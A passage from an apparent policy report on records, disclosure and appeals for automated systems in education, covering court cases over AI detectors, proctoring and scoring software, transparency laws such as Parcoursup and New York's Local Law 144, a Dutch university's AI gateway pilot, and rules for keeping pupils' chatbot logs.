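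The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did find discrimination in how VU Amsterdam handled the student's complaint about Proctorio's software, which the university took seven months to start processing, according to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure. The Institute could not punish anyone, but Proctorio's founder, Olsen, announced in *Our Commitment to Our Principles* that the company was ending its contract with VU because of how the university had treated the complaint.

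### A score of 100 per cent at Adelphi

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay on 7 November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. The professor gave it a zero and on 20 November reported Newby for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100 per cent. Newby denied it the same day and sent in results from two other detectors that his parents had used, both of which gave the essay a 0 per cent chance of being AI-written.

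On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer notified Newby that he was responsible and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor emailed him in some surprise, having expected the officer's team to examine the file and reach its own decision. The professor wrote that the office apparently held students responsible unless they contested the accusation a second time. Newby appealed on 5 December. Two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

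Newby sued in July 2025. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline and ask only whether a decision had a rational basis and whether the university substantially followed its own rules. Adelphi failed both tests. The judge held that the professor's email at the very least undermined the accusation, so the finding had no valid basis. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored his evidence, and made the appeal meaningless by giving it to the officer who had issued the original decision.

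Marber did not decide who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector is accurate. The two scores of 0 per cent don't prove that Newby wrote it, since detectors miss some AI-written text. The tutor might have been a better source of evidence than any of the three detectors, but the university had not considered the evidence in Newby's favour.

The university's report of the violation gave no details of how Turnitin had reached its score, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, an article on a Long Island news site. Better technical records would have helped Newby ask more precise questions, but the professor's email was the record that helped him most in court, because it showed how the university had reached its decision. He had the email only because the professor chose to write to him.

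A second case, *Yang v. Neprash*, suggests that courts pay more attention to the procedure than to the detector. The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student for using AI in an exam, and the student sued several officials. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's guide, explains that the accusation did not depend on a detector. The professor had noticed answers that did not match the student's earlier style and used ideas the class had not covered. A federal court dismissed the complaint in October 2025. A professor's impression of style is hardly easier to check than a detector's score, but the student had a proper opportunity to contest it, with detailed notice of the allegations, an advocate, and the chance to present evidence and appeal.

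Newby's original sanction was a workshop. His mother told Newsday that the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs because a second accusation could have led to expulsion. Few families could afford that, so most students in his position would presumably attend the workshop.

### Scores that Houston teachers could not recalculate

The Houston school district bought value-added scores for its teachers from the software company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results using a secret statistical model. The district used low scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts. The teachers' union and several teachers sued over the scores, and in May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, gave a preliminary ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*.

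Smith rejected the claim that the scores were too irrational for a public body to use, because the US Constitution allows governments to use imprecise methods. But he let the claim about fair procedure go to trial. The teachers had a protected interest in their jobs, so the district could not end their contracts without giving them a real chance to show that it had made a mistake. The mistake could have been a wrongly entered test result or faulty code, and the district did not check the company's calculations. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they received. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, even with the much greater access he had through the lawsuit.

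Correcting a known mistake was also difficult. The model compared teachers with each other, so changing one teacher's data could alter everyone else's score. The district told teachers that it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, and it did not promptly correct individual errors. A perfectly preserved log of the scores would not have helped, because nobody disputed which score the company had issued. The teachers needed the input data and a way to repeat the calculation.

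SAS argued that its method was a trade secret, and Smith did not order the company to publish it. He reasoned that if a public employer can't use a secret formula fairly, the remedy is to stop using the formula for those decisions. The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers while they had no way to verify the scores, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

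The Houston ruling does not bind universities, and students at private universities usually lack the constitutional rights of public employees. Its reasoning is still relevant to automated marking. A student can check a total by adding up the marks for each question, but can't check the marks a language model gave without the supplier's prompt and the original version of the model.

### Computer evidence in the Post Office prosecutions

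British post offices began using the Horizon accounting system, supplied by a firm that Fujitsu owned, in 1999. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, responsible for it. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought most of the cases, and the charges were usually theft, fraud or false accounting.

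The law made those figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the records that contained that evidence.

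The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, for a shortfall of about £26,000, and he represented himself. The High Court held in 2007 that he had to show why accounts he had signed were wrong. He couldn't, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. Pocornie could not examine the software in her case either, but the Dutch Institute responded by asking the university for evidence.

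Fujitsu kept audit data that could have shown what happened in a branch, down to individual transactions. The Post Office had to request extracts, and its contract with Fujitsu limited how many it could get without paying extra. In many prosecutions it did not obtain or disclose them. The Post Office also denied for years that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

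More than 500 sub-postmasters sued together, with commercial funding. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into branch accounts remotely, and that in the older version of the system some of these could look as if the sub-postmaster had made them. A Horizon entry under someone's user name therefore didn't establish that the person had made it. The Canvas logs at Dartmouth had the same weakness, because an idle device could have generated the entries.

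In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and strongly criticised the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. A 2024 Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland but did not change the presumption about computers. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated records, and whether to treat them differently from material that a device merely captures, such as a photograph.

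That distinction could be hard to apply to schools' systems. A webcam recording from an exam is captured material, but software generates the flag that marks the candidate's behaviour as suspicious. The presumption is also a rule for courts, whereas a misconduct panel decides for itself how far to trust a detector or an activity log. A university could therefore adopt a better rule without waiting for legislation.

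### Obtaining the records

The records in these cases were most reliable about when events happened and in what order. Nobody seriously disputed when Canvas received its requests or when the safety staff in Baltimore cancelled the alert. The disputes were about who or what had caused an entry, what a person had known, and why software had produced a result. In the five cases where someone challenged an organisation, it also mattered who could get the information needed to answer those questions.

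| Case | What the challenger could obtain | Time until the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth | Logs that students called incomplete | About 3 months from the charges |
| Amsterdam | VU's statistical report, but not Proctorio's study | Over 2 years from the exams |
| Adelphi | The score and the professor's email | 14 months from the accusation |
| Houston | More of the underlying data and code, through a lawsuit | About 3 years from the lawsuit |
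| Horizon | Little until the group lawsuit | Up to two decades |

Access to the evidence was not enough by itself. Pocornie's supporters saw VU's report and criticised it in detail, but still lost the argument about the software. In Houston, even an expert with special access could not reproduce the scores. But people without access had to guess what had gone wrong. Castleton could say only that the money wasn't missing, and the Dartmouth students were at first arguing about entries they had not fully seen.

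A tribunal can compensate for poor access by changing who bears the risk of a missing record. Kun points out that a forum can penalise a refusal to answer a request for information, as well as the conduct under investigation. Similarly, under the Dutch Institute's interim decision, VU would have lost if it had produced nothing better, and it responded with the comparison it had previously left out. Smith's reasoning in Houston also placed the consequences of secrecy on the organisation that chose a secret method.

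One objection to this approach is that a university that bought a detector in good faith may be unable to force the supplier to release anything, and a student who did cheat could escape because of a missing file. But the university, unlike the student, can reduce that risk by requiring in the contract that the supplier provide the records for any disputed case. The university may also have other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the student about the essay, so losing the detector's records need not end the case.

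The invented history student would need access to the evidence before the hearing. The university could send the accusation together with the log entry, the lecturer's referral, the detector's error rate at the 0.80 threshold and the name of someone who can explain them. It could also let an adviser question the supplier. The Dartmouth students were already facing expulsion when their school received the supplier's explanation of its log.

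## Recurring disclosures where they have been tried

Most of the people in those disputes had to fight for information after the harm was done. A report published every term or year should reach people before they apply for a place, buy a product or face an accusation. Governments have required such reports in university admissions, hiring, social media and public administration, and researchers have checked how many organisations comply and what they publish.

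### When publication changes conduct

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure policies in fields such as food safety, corporate finance and pollution. They concluded that disclosure works only as part of a cycle. Readers have to see the information while making a decision, understand it, and choose differently because of it. The organisation that published it must then notice the change and find it worthwhile to improve.

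The hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed since 1998 are a textbook example of disclosure, but the evidence that they made anyone safer is disputed. Customers see the grade at the door, when they can still go elsewhere, and the owner notices if they do. An early study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found that they did not support this effect, partly because a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California just before grading began.

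Unlike diners choosing a restaurant, students can't pick a different AI-text detector, so a report on the detector has to reach someone who can, such as a university senate deciding whether to renew the contract. People choosing between university courses have a choice more like a diner's, so France's admissions platform is a fairer test of disclosure.

### Parcoursup's reports after each round

About 980,000 people applied to nearly 25,000 programmes through France's admissions platform, Parcoursup, in 2025, according to the parliamentary report *Mission flash sur Parcoursup* (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026). The national algorithm that matches applicants to places is public and does not assess applications. A committee of teachers on each programme ranks the applicants, often starting from a preliminary ranking that a spreadsheet calculates from their marks. The French call these spreadsheets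 "local algorithms", although many are simple formulas. Committees have good reason to use them. One lycée in Bordeaux received 2,935 applications for 96 places in 2018, and Courbon and Gumbs note that spending ten minutes on each would have taken one person 489 hours.

On 3 April 2020 France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2020), ruled that institutions must publish their criteria after each admissions round and state how far they used algorithms to examine applications. They did not have to publish the algorithms, and the committees' deliberations stayed secret. A decree of February 2021 made it a legal duty to publish a report on the platform.

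After the 2020 round, Parcoursup's ethics and scientific committee, CESP, looked over about 10,000 reports that programmes had published. The higher education ministry put the number published at more than 11,000 a year in 2023, in its answer to *Problèmes de transparence de Parcoursup*, a written question from the member of parliament Latombe.

CESP found the ministry's template clear and thought programmes followed it fairly well, but the contents varied widely. Some programmes explained their preliminary scoring in detail, while others gave no numbers. Some used a ranking algorithm without mentioning it or denied using one, and applicants would have had no way to detect a false denial. School inspectors told the committee that at some prestigious lycées a single teacher ran the algorithm and kept its workings secret.

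In March 2024 the committee's president, Gilles Roussel, said it was repeating advice from several earlier reports and that many feasible improvements had not been made, according to News Tank's *Parcoursup : « Continuer à améliorer la transparence des critères de classement »* (2024). A year later, *7e rapport annuel au Parlement* (Roussel, Blaise and colleagues, 2025) focused on selective programmes, which can reject applicants outright instead of ranking them. Nearly one in five of the sought-after selective programmes ranked too few applicants to fill their places, leaving an estimated 12,500 places unfilled in 2023. The committee wanted these programmes to publish their grounds for rejection in a form that applicants could check.

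In February 2026 Courbon and Gumbs still found the ranking methods opaque and reported that these methods often went beyond the criteria on the platform. They asked programmes to publish their local algorithms and any criteria that automatically exclude applicants.

The ministry argues that secrecy protects the committees' independence, and that rejected applicants can ask a programme for its reasons. CESP found it understandable that the ministry had kept the template general, partly to win institutions' cooperation and partly to avoid legal challenges. But rejected applicants often need the same details that would expose a programme to a challenge.

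The reports also come too late for the applicants they describe. The Académie de Lille's *Mémo Rapport public* tells programmes to draw lessons from the 2025 round and give advice to future candidates. Such advice is useful, but giving it is different from accounting for past decisions. Since 2025 the platform has also let applicants see how people with similar profiles fared in previous years. They can use this before they apply, so it meets Fung, Graham and Weil's first condition. The second condition is harder to meet, because a programme with thirty applicants for every place loses little if its vague report puts a few of them off.

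### Yearly bias audits in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion to have an independent bias audit no more than a year old. They must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

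In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 students to search for these documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5 per cent) had posted an audit.

The 95 per cent of employers with no audit online did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool plays a large enough part in the decision, for example because its score outweighs every other factor, and employers judge this for themselves. An employer that posted no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Zhao's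 method for checking claims against records would rate most of these employers "undecidable", because no independent record lists who uses a covered tool.

Yearly audits should at least let readers compare one year with the next. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, published up to November 2024. They found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some organisations posted the new report at the old one's web address, so the earlier report was lost unless somebody had saved a copy. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a tool had changed between audits. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports.

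In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was also unknown. Suppose a tool selects 10 of the 20 applicants known to belong to a small group, and half of the applicants in the group with the highest selection rate, so that the impact ratio is 1. If another 20 applicants of unknown background all belong to the small group and were all rejected, that group's selection rate falls to 10 in 40 and the ratio to 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that on this extreme assumption 70 per cent of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

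Employers can also pool their data with data from other employers using the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit concerned the employer that posted it. A university that publishes its supplier's average error rate as its own would create the same confusion.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. That may be weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer has a reason not to post a bad result that a rejected candidate could use in a discrimination claim. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

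The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The State Comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review found enforcement "ineffective". The department checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, only three reached the right place.

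The Comptroller's statement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Complaints are a poor way to enforce a disclosure law, because candidates who never learn about a tool have no reason to complain about it.

New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. State auditors found that the list relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the March 2026 list contained a record number of tools. The record number could mean that agencies were reporting more fully or using more tools.

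### Microsoft's commitments to schools

Schools can also require reports by contract, without a law. Keierleber reports that the teachers' union rider Microsoft accepted binds the company only in districts that add it to their contracts. The rider's ten principles include the rules on data and breaches and a ban on companion-style chatbots designed to make pupils emotionally attached.

None of the terms that Keierleber describes requires regular reporting. The closest is the duty to give notice of data breaches, which applies only when a breach occurs. On 2 December Microsoft also published a guide for parents on how schools use its AI tools and what controls teachers have. It does not show how many hours pupils in each district spent using the tools last term or how often a safety filter failed.

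Critics want more than information about privacy. Kelly Clancy, the New York parent who called the standards a "nothingburger", said they failed to address AI's effects on children's well-being and learning. To answer her, a district would have to report how much pupils used the tools and compare their progress with that of similar pupils who didn't use them. Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, pointed out that the industry has made such commitments before.

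A district could add a clause to the rider requiring figures each term on use, faults and complaints. If a report were missing, the district could then seek the same remedies as for any other breach of the rider.

### Platforms, government departments and AI developers

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires two overlapping disclosures from the largest online platforms. They must publish a report on content moderation every six months. Since September 2023 they have also had to submit a statement of reasons to the European Commission's public database each time they remove or restrict a user's content.

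In a 2023 study, Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. They compared these with the platforms' own reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's data. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million records from November 2023 and concluded that the database's design left platforms too much discretion over what to disclose. The Commission has since introduced standard templates for the reports, covering data collected from July 2025.

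Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci could find contradictions because platforms had to report the same decisions both individually and as totals. A university's auditors could likewise count the flags in its decision log and check the count against the termly report. If the log is incomplete, both figures could be wrong in the same way.

The British government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Departments must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals directly with the public, including its purpose, data, risks and human oversight. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had been published by that January. As in New York, a missing record could mean either that a department had no such tool or that it had failed to declare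 one.

Disclosure can also decline. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores leading AI developers out of 100. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit information themselves, including some that had not been public. In the December 2025 edition it fell to 40. The researchers had revised the indicators and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. But scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, so a high score was still possible under the revised indicators.

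When Meta released its LLaMA language model, it listed the sources of the training data with percentages. For Llama 2, it mentioned only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", as the US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). The agency argued that standard, regular disclosure is more useful than disclosure at the company's discretion. A school could use its contracts to require that each new report include at least the same fields as the last one.

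### Twenty-six versions between two reports

Even a complete and honest report can miss changes in a product that its supplier updates often. Sackley (2026), in *Pluralistic idealism alone won’t govern the future*, gives the example of a university support chatbot that changes every week. An audit six months later may confirm that it complies with the rules, but cannot show how the chatbot's tone changed in the meantime, or when it refused to answer or passed a student on to a person.

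A product updated weekly goes through about 26 versions in half a year. Suppose a university tests each weekly version of its AI-text detector on the same 1,000 essays, all written by students before ChatGPT existed. Twenty-five versions wrongly flag 10 essays each, and one faulty version flags 60. A half-yearly report that combined the tests would show 310 wrong flags in 26,000, or 1.2 per cent, which is close to the usual 1 per cent. A report that listed the results by version would show the faulty version's rate of 6 per cent.

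The harm also depends on when the faulty version runs. If a quarter of the half-year's essays arrive in that week because of a deadline, the average honest student's chance of a wrong flag rises to 2.25 per cent. If the university takes eight weeks to publish its report, the report will appear 33 weeks after the first of the 26 versions went out of use, probably too late for most students to appeal.

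Monthly reports would still cover four or five versions each and give staff six times as many to write. Testing every update before using it would be better. The supplier would announce each new version, and the university would run the 1,000 essays through it and postpone the update if it wrongly flagged more than 20. The version that flagged 60 would never reach students. A smaller deterioration could still get through, since a version with a true error rate of 2 per cent would exceed the limit a little less than half the time. A larger set of essays would catch more such changes.

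This works only if the contract lets the university stay on the old version and someone has the authority to refuse the new one. Sackley describes an admissions system that begins marking down applicants from certain departments. Responsibility is divided between admissions staff, IT, lawyers and the supplier, so nobody stops the system until the round is over. Half-yearly reports still help with spotting slower trends and deciding whether to keep the product, but a mid-term fault needs a quicker response.

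### Small groups and small numbers

Averages can hide harm to a group of students, as with the second-language writers, especially when the group is small. If a detector wrongly flags 6 per cent of 300 honest essays by one group and 1 per cent of 19,700 honest essays by other students, the overall rate is 1.1 per cent.

Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. As a result, Gerchick and colleagues often found no ratio for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. If a university copied this rule, its auditors could leave out the group in the example, which wrote 1.5 per cent of the essays.

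Publishing results for every group creates a different danger, that of exposing individual students. If a report shows that a misconduct panel found against one of the four deaf students in the history department, classmates may work out who it was, and the other three will fall under suspicion too. Leaving that number blank may not help, because anyone can calculate it if the report gives a total of 96 upheld cases and the other groups add up to 95. Subtracting one report's figures from another's can also reveal a student, if one covers the autumn term and the other covers the autumn and spring terms together.

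Rounding every figure to the nearest ten, as Statistics Netherlands did in the student finance investigation, makes such calculations harder. The university could also combine several years, but this would mix results from many versions of the detector. Reporting group error rates from the old test essays would avoid some of the problem, because nobody could use those rates to work out who has faced a misconduct panel. The university would need a few hundred essays from each group for a reasonably precise rate. A small committee with a duty of confidentiality could examine the actual misconduct figures.

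### A report for a school board or senate

The Department for Education's standards in England already call for regular reports to staff about pupils' use of AI products. A school board or university senate instead has to decide whether to keep a system, change its settings or stop using it. A report for that purpose could be a few pages long if it contained the following.

| Content | What the board or senate can do with it |
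|---|---|
| Every AI system that affects marks, admissions, discipline or safety, with a signed "none" from departments that use none | Ask about systems it knows of that are missing from the list |
| Each change of version, threshold or instructions, with its date and who approved it | Question changes that nobody approved |
| Cases scored, flagged, referred, upheld and overturned, defined as in the last report | Look into sudden rises or falls |
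| Errors on the institution's own test material, listed by version | Change the threshold or suspend the system |
| Error rates by group, and how many people's group is unknown | Order a closer check of a disparity |
| Complaints and faults, and how long staff took to correct them | Demand repairs or compensation from the supplier |
| What staff did about the board's previous decisions | Follow up on anything they have not done |

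Having department heads sign a statement of "none" when they have nothing to report addresses the weakness in New York's law. A head who doesn't reply may have forgotten, but one who signs a false statement is accountable for it. The institution should also keep each old report online at a separate web address so that readers can compare them.

An internal auditor should check a sample of the figures against the logs and other records before the meeting. The report should reach the board a few months before the contract comes up for renewal, when the board can still choose another product and the supplier has a strong reason to fix any problems it reveals.

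## Surveys and field reports: whether schools and universities can keep and use the records

A school board can receive a useful report only if somebody has kept the records behind it and knows how to read them. There is little evidence on how often that happens. The most detailed account comes from a Dutch university that ran its own AI platform for half a year.

### A university that built its own gateway

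Fontys ICT, the computing school of a university of applied sciences, gave 300 users access to language models from several companies through one website. Huijts and Suilen (2025), who designed and ran the six-month pilot, describe it in *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*. Before the pilot, students and lecturers used whichever chatbots they liked, those who could pay got better ones, and lecturers could not check which tools students had used on submitted work.

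On the new platform, every request passed through a gateway, a program between the users and the companies' models. The gateway checked that the user had permission and enough budget, then forwarded the request. For each request, it logged the user, the model, the time, the amount of text sent and returned, and the cost, but not the text itself.

Suppose a lecturer there had pasted the history student's essay into a chatbot. The log might show the lecturer's account, the model, the time (14:02 on 16 October), about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of input, 300 of output and a cost of one cent. An appeals committee could confirm that the lecturer had used a model that afternoon and the input was about the right length for an essay of 1,812 words. It could not tell whether the lecturer had asked for a mark or a list of spelling mistakes.

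The university also wrote its own model cards, based on the ethical requirements that Puhlfürß and colleagues had collected. Each card had twelve sections: name and version, provider and hosting, technical specifications, intended use, limitations, training data, privacy, legal compliance, cost, sustainability, comparable alternatives, and who at the university may use the model. A buyer is better placed than a supplier to write the section on alternatives, since few suppliers would recommend a cheaper competitor.

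Users had to acknowledge certain risks in a pop-up before they could use a model. For Claude Sonnet 4, they ticked separate boxes about processing in the United States, undisclosed training data, the risk of false answers, and cost. They could not accept everything at once, and they could open the full card with one click. Huijts and Suilen believe this gives auditors evidence of deliberate consent, but they also compare the pop-up to a cookie notice, which many people dismiss without reading.

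The sample card, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, contains mistakes that a second reader could have caught. It gives the model's release date as September 2024, although the identifier beside the date ends in 20250929, and it dates the last compliance review to almost a year before the model came out. One section lists the price of a rival model, GPT-4o, as 3 to 15 cents per million tokens, and another lists it as 5 to 15 euros. The university's gateway stored no conversations, but Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, held them for 30 days. Anthropic had agreed to delete most of them after that, but the card states that the university could not verify that it did.

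The gateway enforced the rules reliably, but the university kept poor records of who had made them and why. The team had no written criteria for adding or removing a model and no chain of approval. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 available one day after release, partly to test how quickly it could add a model, and so had almost no time to test the model itself. The same small group decided who could connect their own software to the gateway, and recorded its approvals in emails. Huijts and Suilen admit that this produced inconsistent decisions and "little audit trail". Ojewale and colleagues' proposal to log approvals alongside technical events would address this weakness.

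Nobody was responsible for tracking changes to the companies' terms either. Huijts and Suilen write that their informal approach was enough only because no terms changed during the pilot.

They also have not yet tested whether the cards improve users' choices. The university could easily study this by showing the risk boxes to a random half of new users and using the gateway's log to compare how often each half chose a model hosted in Europe.

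Huijts and Suilen recommend appointing an AI officer, or a small team, with the authority to approve models and the duty to keep the cards up to date. Their pilot covered general chatbots, not systems that grade or flag students. It took place in a computing school with engineers on hand, and the same work would be harder in a primary school.

### What surveys show about capacity

In a survey by EDUCAUSE (2025), an association for people who work with technology in higher education, only 9 per cent of respondents said their institution's cybersecurity and privacy policies were adequate for AI-related risks. Respondents could also choose a middle answer, so the rest did not necessarily consider the policies inadequate. EdTech Magazine's *An Overview of AI Governance in Education* (2026) repeated the 9 per cent figure. Slides from EDUCAUSE break the answers down by size of institution.

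| Institutions | Adequate | Somewhat adequate | Not at all adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (297 respondents) | 15% | 61% | 24% |
| Smallest (147 respondents) | 6% | 50% | 44% |

So at least half of each group thought their policies somewhat adequate, though small institutions were clearly worse off. EDUCAUSE ran the survey two years ago, in November 2024. It asked about security and privacy, so it can't show how many institutions could produce a complete decision log for an appeal.

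Only 2 per cent of respondents said their institution was paying for new AI-related costs from new sources of funding, so most institutions would have to use their existing budgets to pay for the staff time that keeping logs requires.

EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* reports that 94 per cent of respondents had used AI tools for work in the previous six months, but only 54 per cent knew of any policies on using them for work. Staff who don't know the policy are more likely to use tools that the university doesn't log. Just 13 per cent said their institution measured the return on its AI tools.

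School districts have even more products to judge. Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026) cites a report by the education technology company Instructure, which found that districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools, of which students and teachers used four on average. Many of the 3,001 may not involve AI, but spending half an hour on the documents for each would take one person about 1,500 hours, most of a working year. The superintendent in Allentown, Pennsylvania, told Stateline that the burden falls entirely on individual districts and that state guidance would help.

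Some districts test products themselves. Sumner County in Tennessee tried an AI reading tool in one classroom for five days, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, so it could compare classes with and without the tool. People also notice things during a trial that nobody thought to record. A researcher told Stateline about a middle school teacher who noticed, while piloting a product, that it misread or unfairly penalised English learners.

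New York City Public Schools, the largest school system in the country, currently reviews software for privacy and security but not for algorithmic bias or teaching effectiveness, which it promises to add in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. Gaines (2026), in *Schools struggle to measure how much AI experiments are helping*, found that many schools trying out AI have trouble telling whether it helps or harms their students.

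### Putting the duties into purchase contracts

States could help districts that can't judge products on their own. *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, a June 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes common rules for buying high-risk systems, including those that affect grading, discipline or placement.

Before signing a contract, a district would complete a checklist covering the product's error rates, who had tested it, and whether the tester had a financial interest in the sale. It would also publish an impact assessment with a two- or three-page summary for parents. The contract would give the district, the state or an independent evaluator access to performance records and the right to audit. Each year the district would publish the system's errors, complaints, results by group, and how often staff overrode it.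 Authorisation would lapse after three years unless the district could show that the system was accurate and useful.

The federation's three-year limit is the most original of these ideas because a school would have to stop using a system unless somebody produced evidence for keeping it. Under an ordinary renewable contract, the system tends to stay if a busy school board does nothing.

The proposed contract clauses do not mention a decision log, although a district couldn't count overrides without one. A low override rate could mean that the system is accurate or that teachers accept whatever it suggests. Someone would have to re-mark a random sample of the work to find out which. The memo describes the necessary investment as modest but gives no estimate, and few districts could pay for independent audits on their own. It suggests that states work with public universities and offer an optional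 list of approved products so that districts don't repeat each other's reviews.

A right to audit is of little use if the software gives an auditor nothing to examine. *Audits for Trust* (Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) describes three things that suppliers of learning software should build in from the start. The first is a set of checkable claims about whether the system's outputs are correct, whether it is useful and whether it meets ethical and legal standards. The second is evidence about the data, the model and the whole system, in the form of documents, source material and logs. The third is a way for auditors to test the claims, such as a connection through which they can submit their own cases and see the results.

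Fernsel and colleagues applied an auditing framework to the dropout prediction feature in Moodle, an open-source learning platform that many universities use. Anyone can read Moodle's code, but they found that incomplete documentation, weak monitoring tools and a lack of test data limited what an auditor could establish.

Moodle comes with an untrained model, which each institution trains on its own students' records. Two universities with the same version of Moodle can therefore have models with different error rates, and no card from Moodle's developers could give the right figure for both. Each university would have to test its own model and write its own card.

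### Whether to keep what pupils write

Auditors and investigators want complete logs, and England's product standards already call for suppliers to record pupils' prompts and the responses. If a tutoring chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, staff need to read the exchange to learn what went wrong.

The objection is that such a log puts children under surveillance. Pupils may tell a chatbot about an illness, a parent's drinking or their sexuality, and they may stop asking for help if they know a teacher could read the log. Stateline reports that students and parents in Arizona and Kansas have sued school districts in federal court over Gaggle, software that scans activity on school accounts for signs of danger. They argue that the software violates their constitutional rights.

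Whether a school can keep and use stored conversations also depends on the company that stores them. Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy, and prosecutors charged its founder with fraud. Allentown requires suppliers to agree that chat logs belong exclusively to the district. This requirement helps the district if a supplier fails or wants to sell the data, but it doesn't determine which staff may read the logs.

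The table compares four ways of handling a pupil's complaint that a tutor gave dangerous advice.

| What the school keeps | What staff can find out | Cost to pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation, for years | Exactly what the tutor wrote | Anyone with access, or a hacker, could read years of private messages |
| Every conversation for 30 days, then only times and amounts of use | What the tutor wrote, if the pupil complains within 30 days | The same risk, limited to a month of messages |
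| Only times and amounts of use | That a conversation took place | Habits remain visible, such as using the tutor at 3 am |
| Times and amounts of use, plus a fingerprint of each conversation, while the pupil keeps the text | Whether the pupil's copy is genuine | The pupil must have saved the conversation |

The last option gives pupils the most control, but a frightened ten-year-old is unlikely to have saved the evidence. For young children, keeping conversations for a short period seems better, as long as staff open them only after a complaint or a safety alert and the system logs each access.

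Keeping records of grading tools and detectors conflicts less with student privacy. The school already holds the essay, so a log that adds the essay's digital fingerprint, the score, and the tool's version and instructions reveals little more about the student. Schools could reasonably keep full records of systems used to judge pupils and far less detailed records of those pupils confide in.

### Deleting entries from a permanent log

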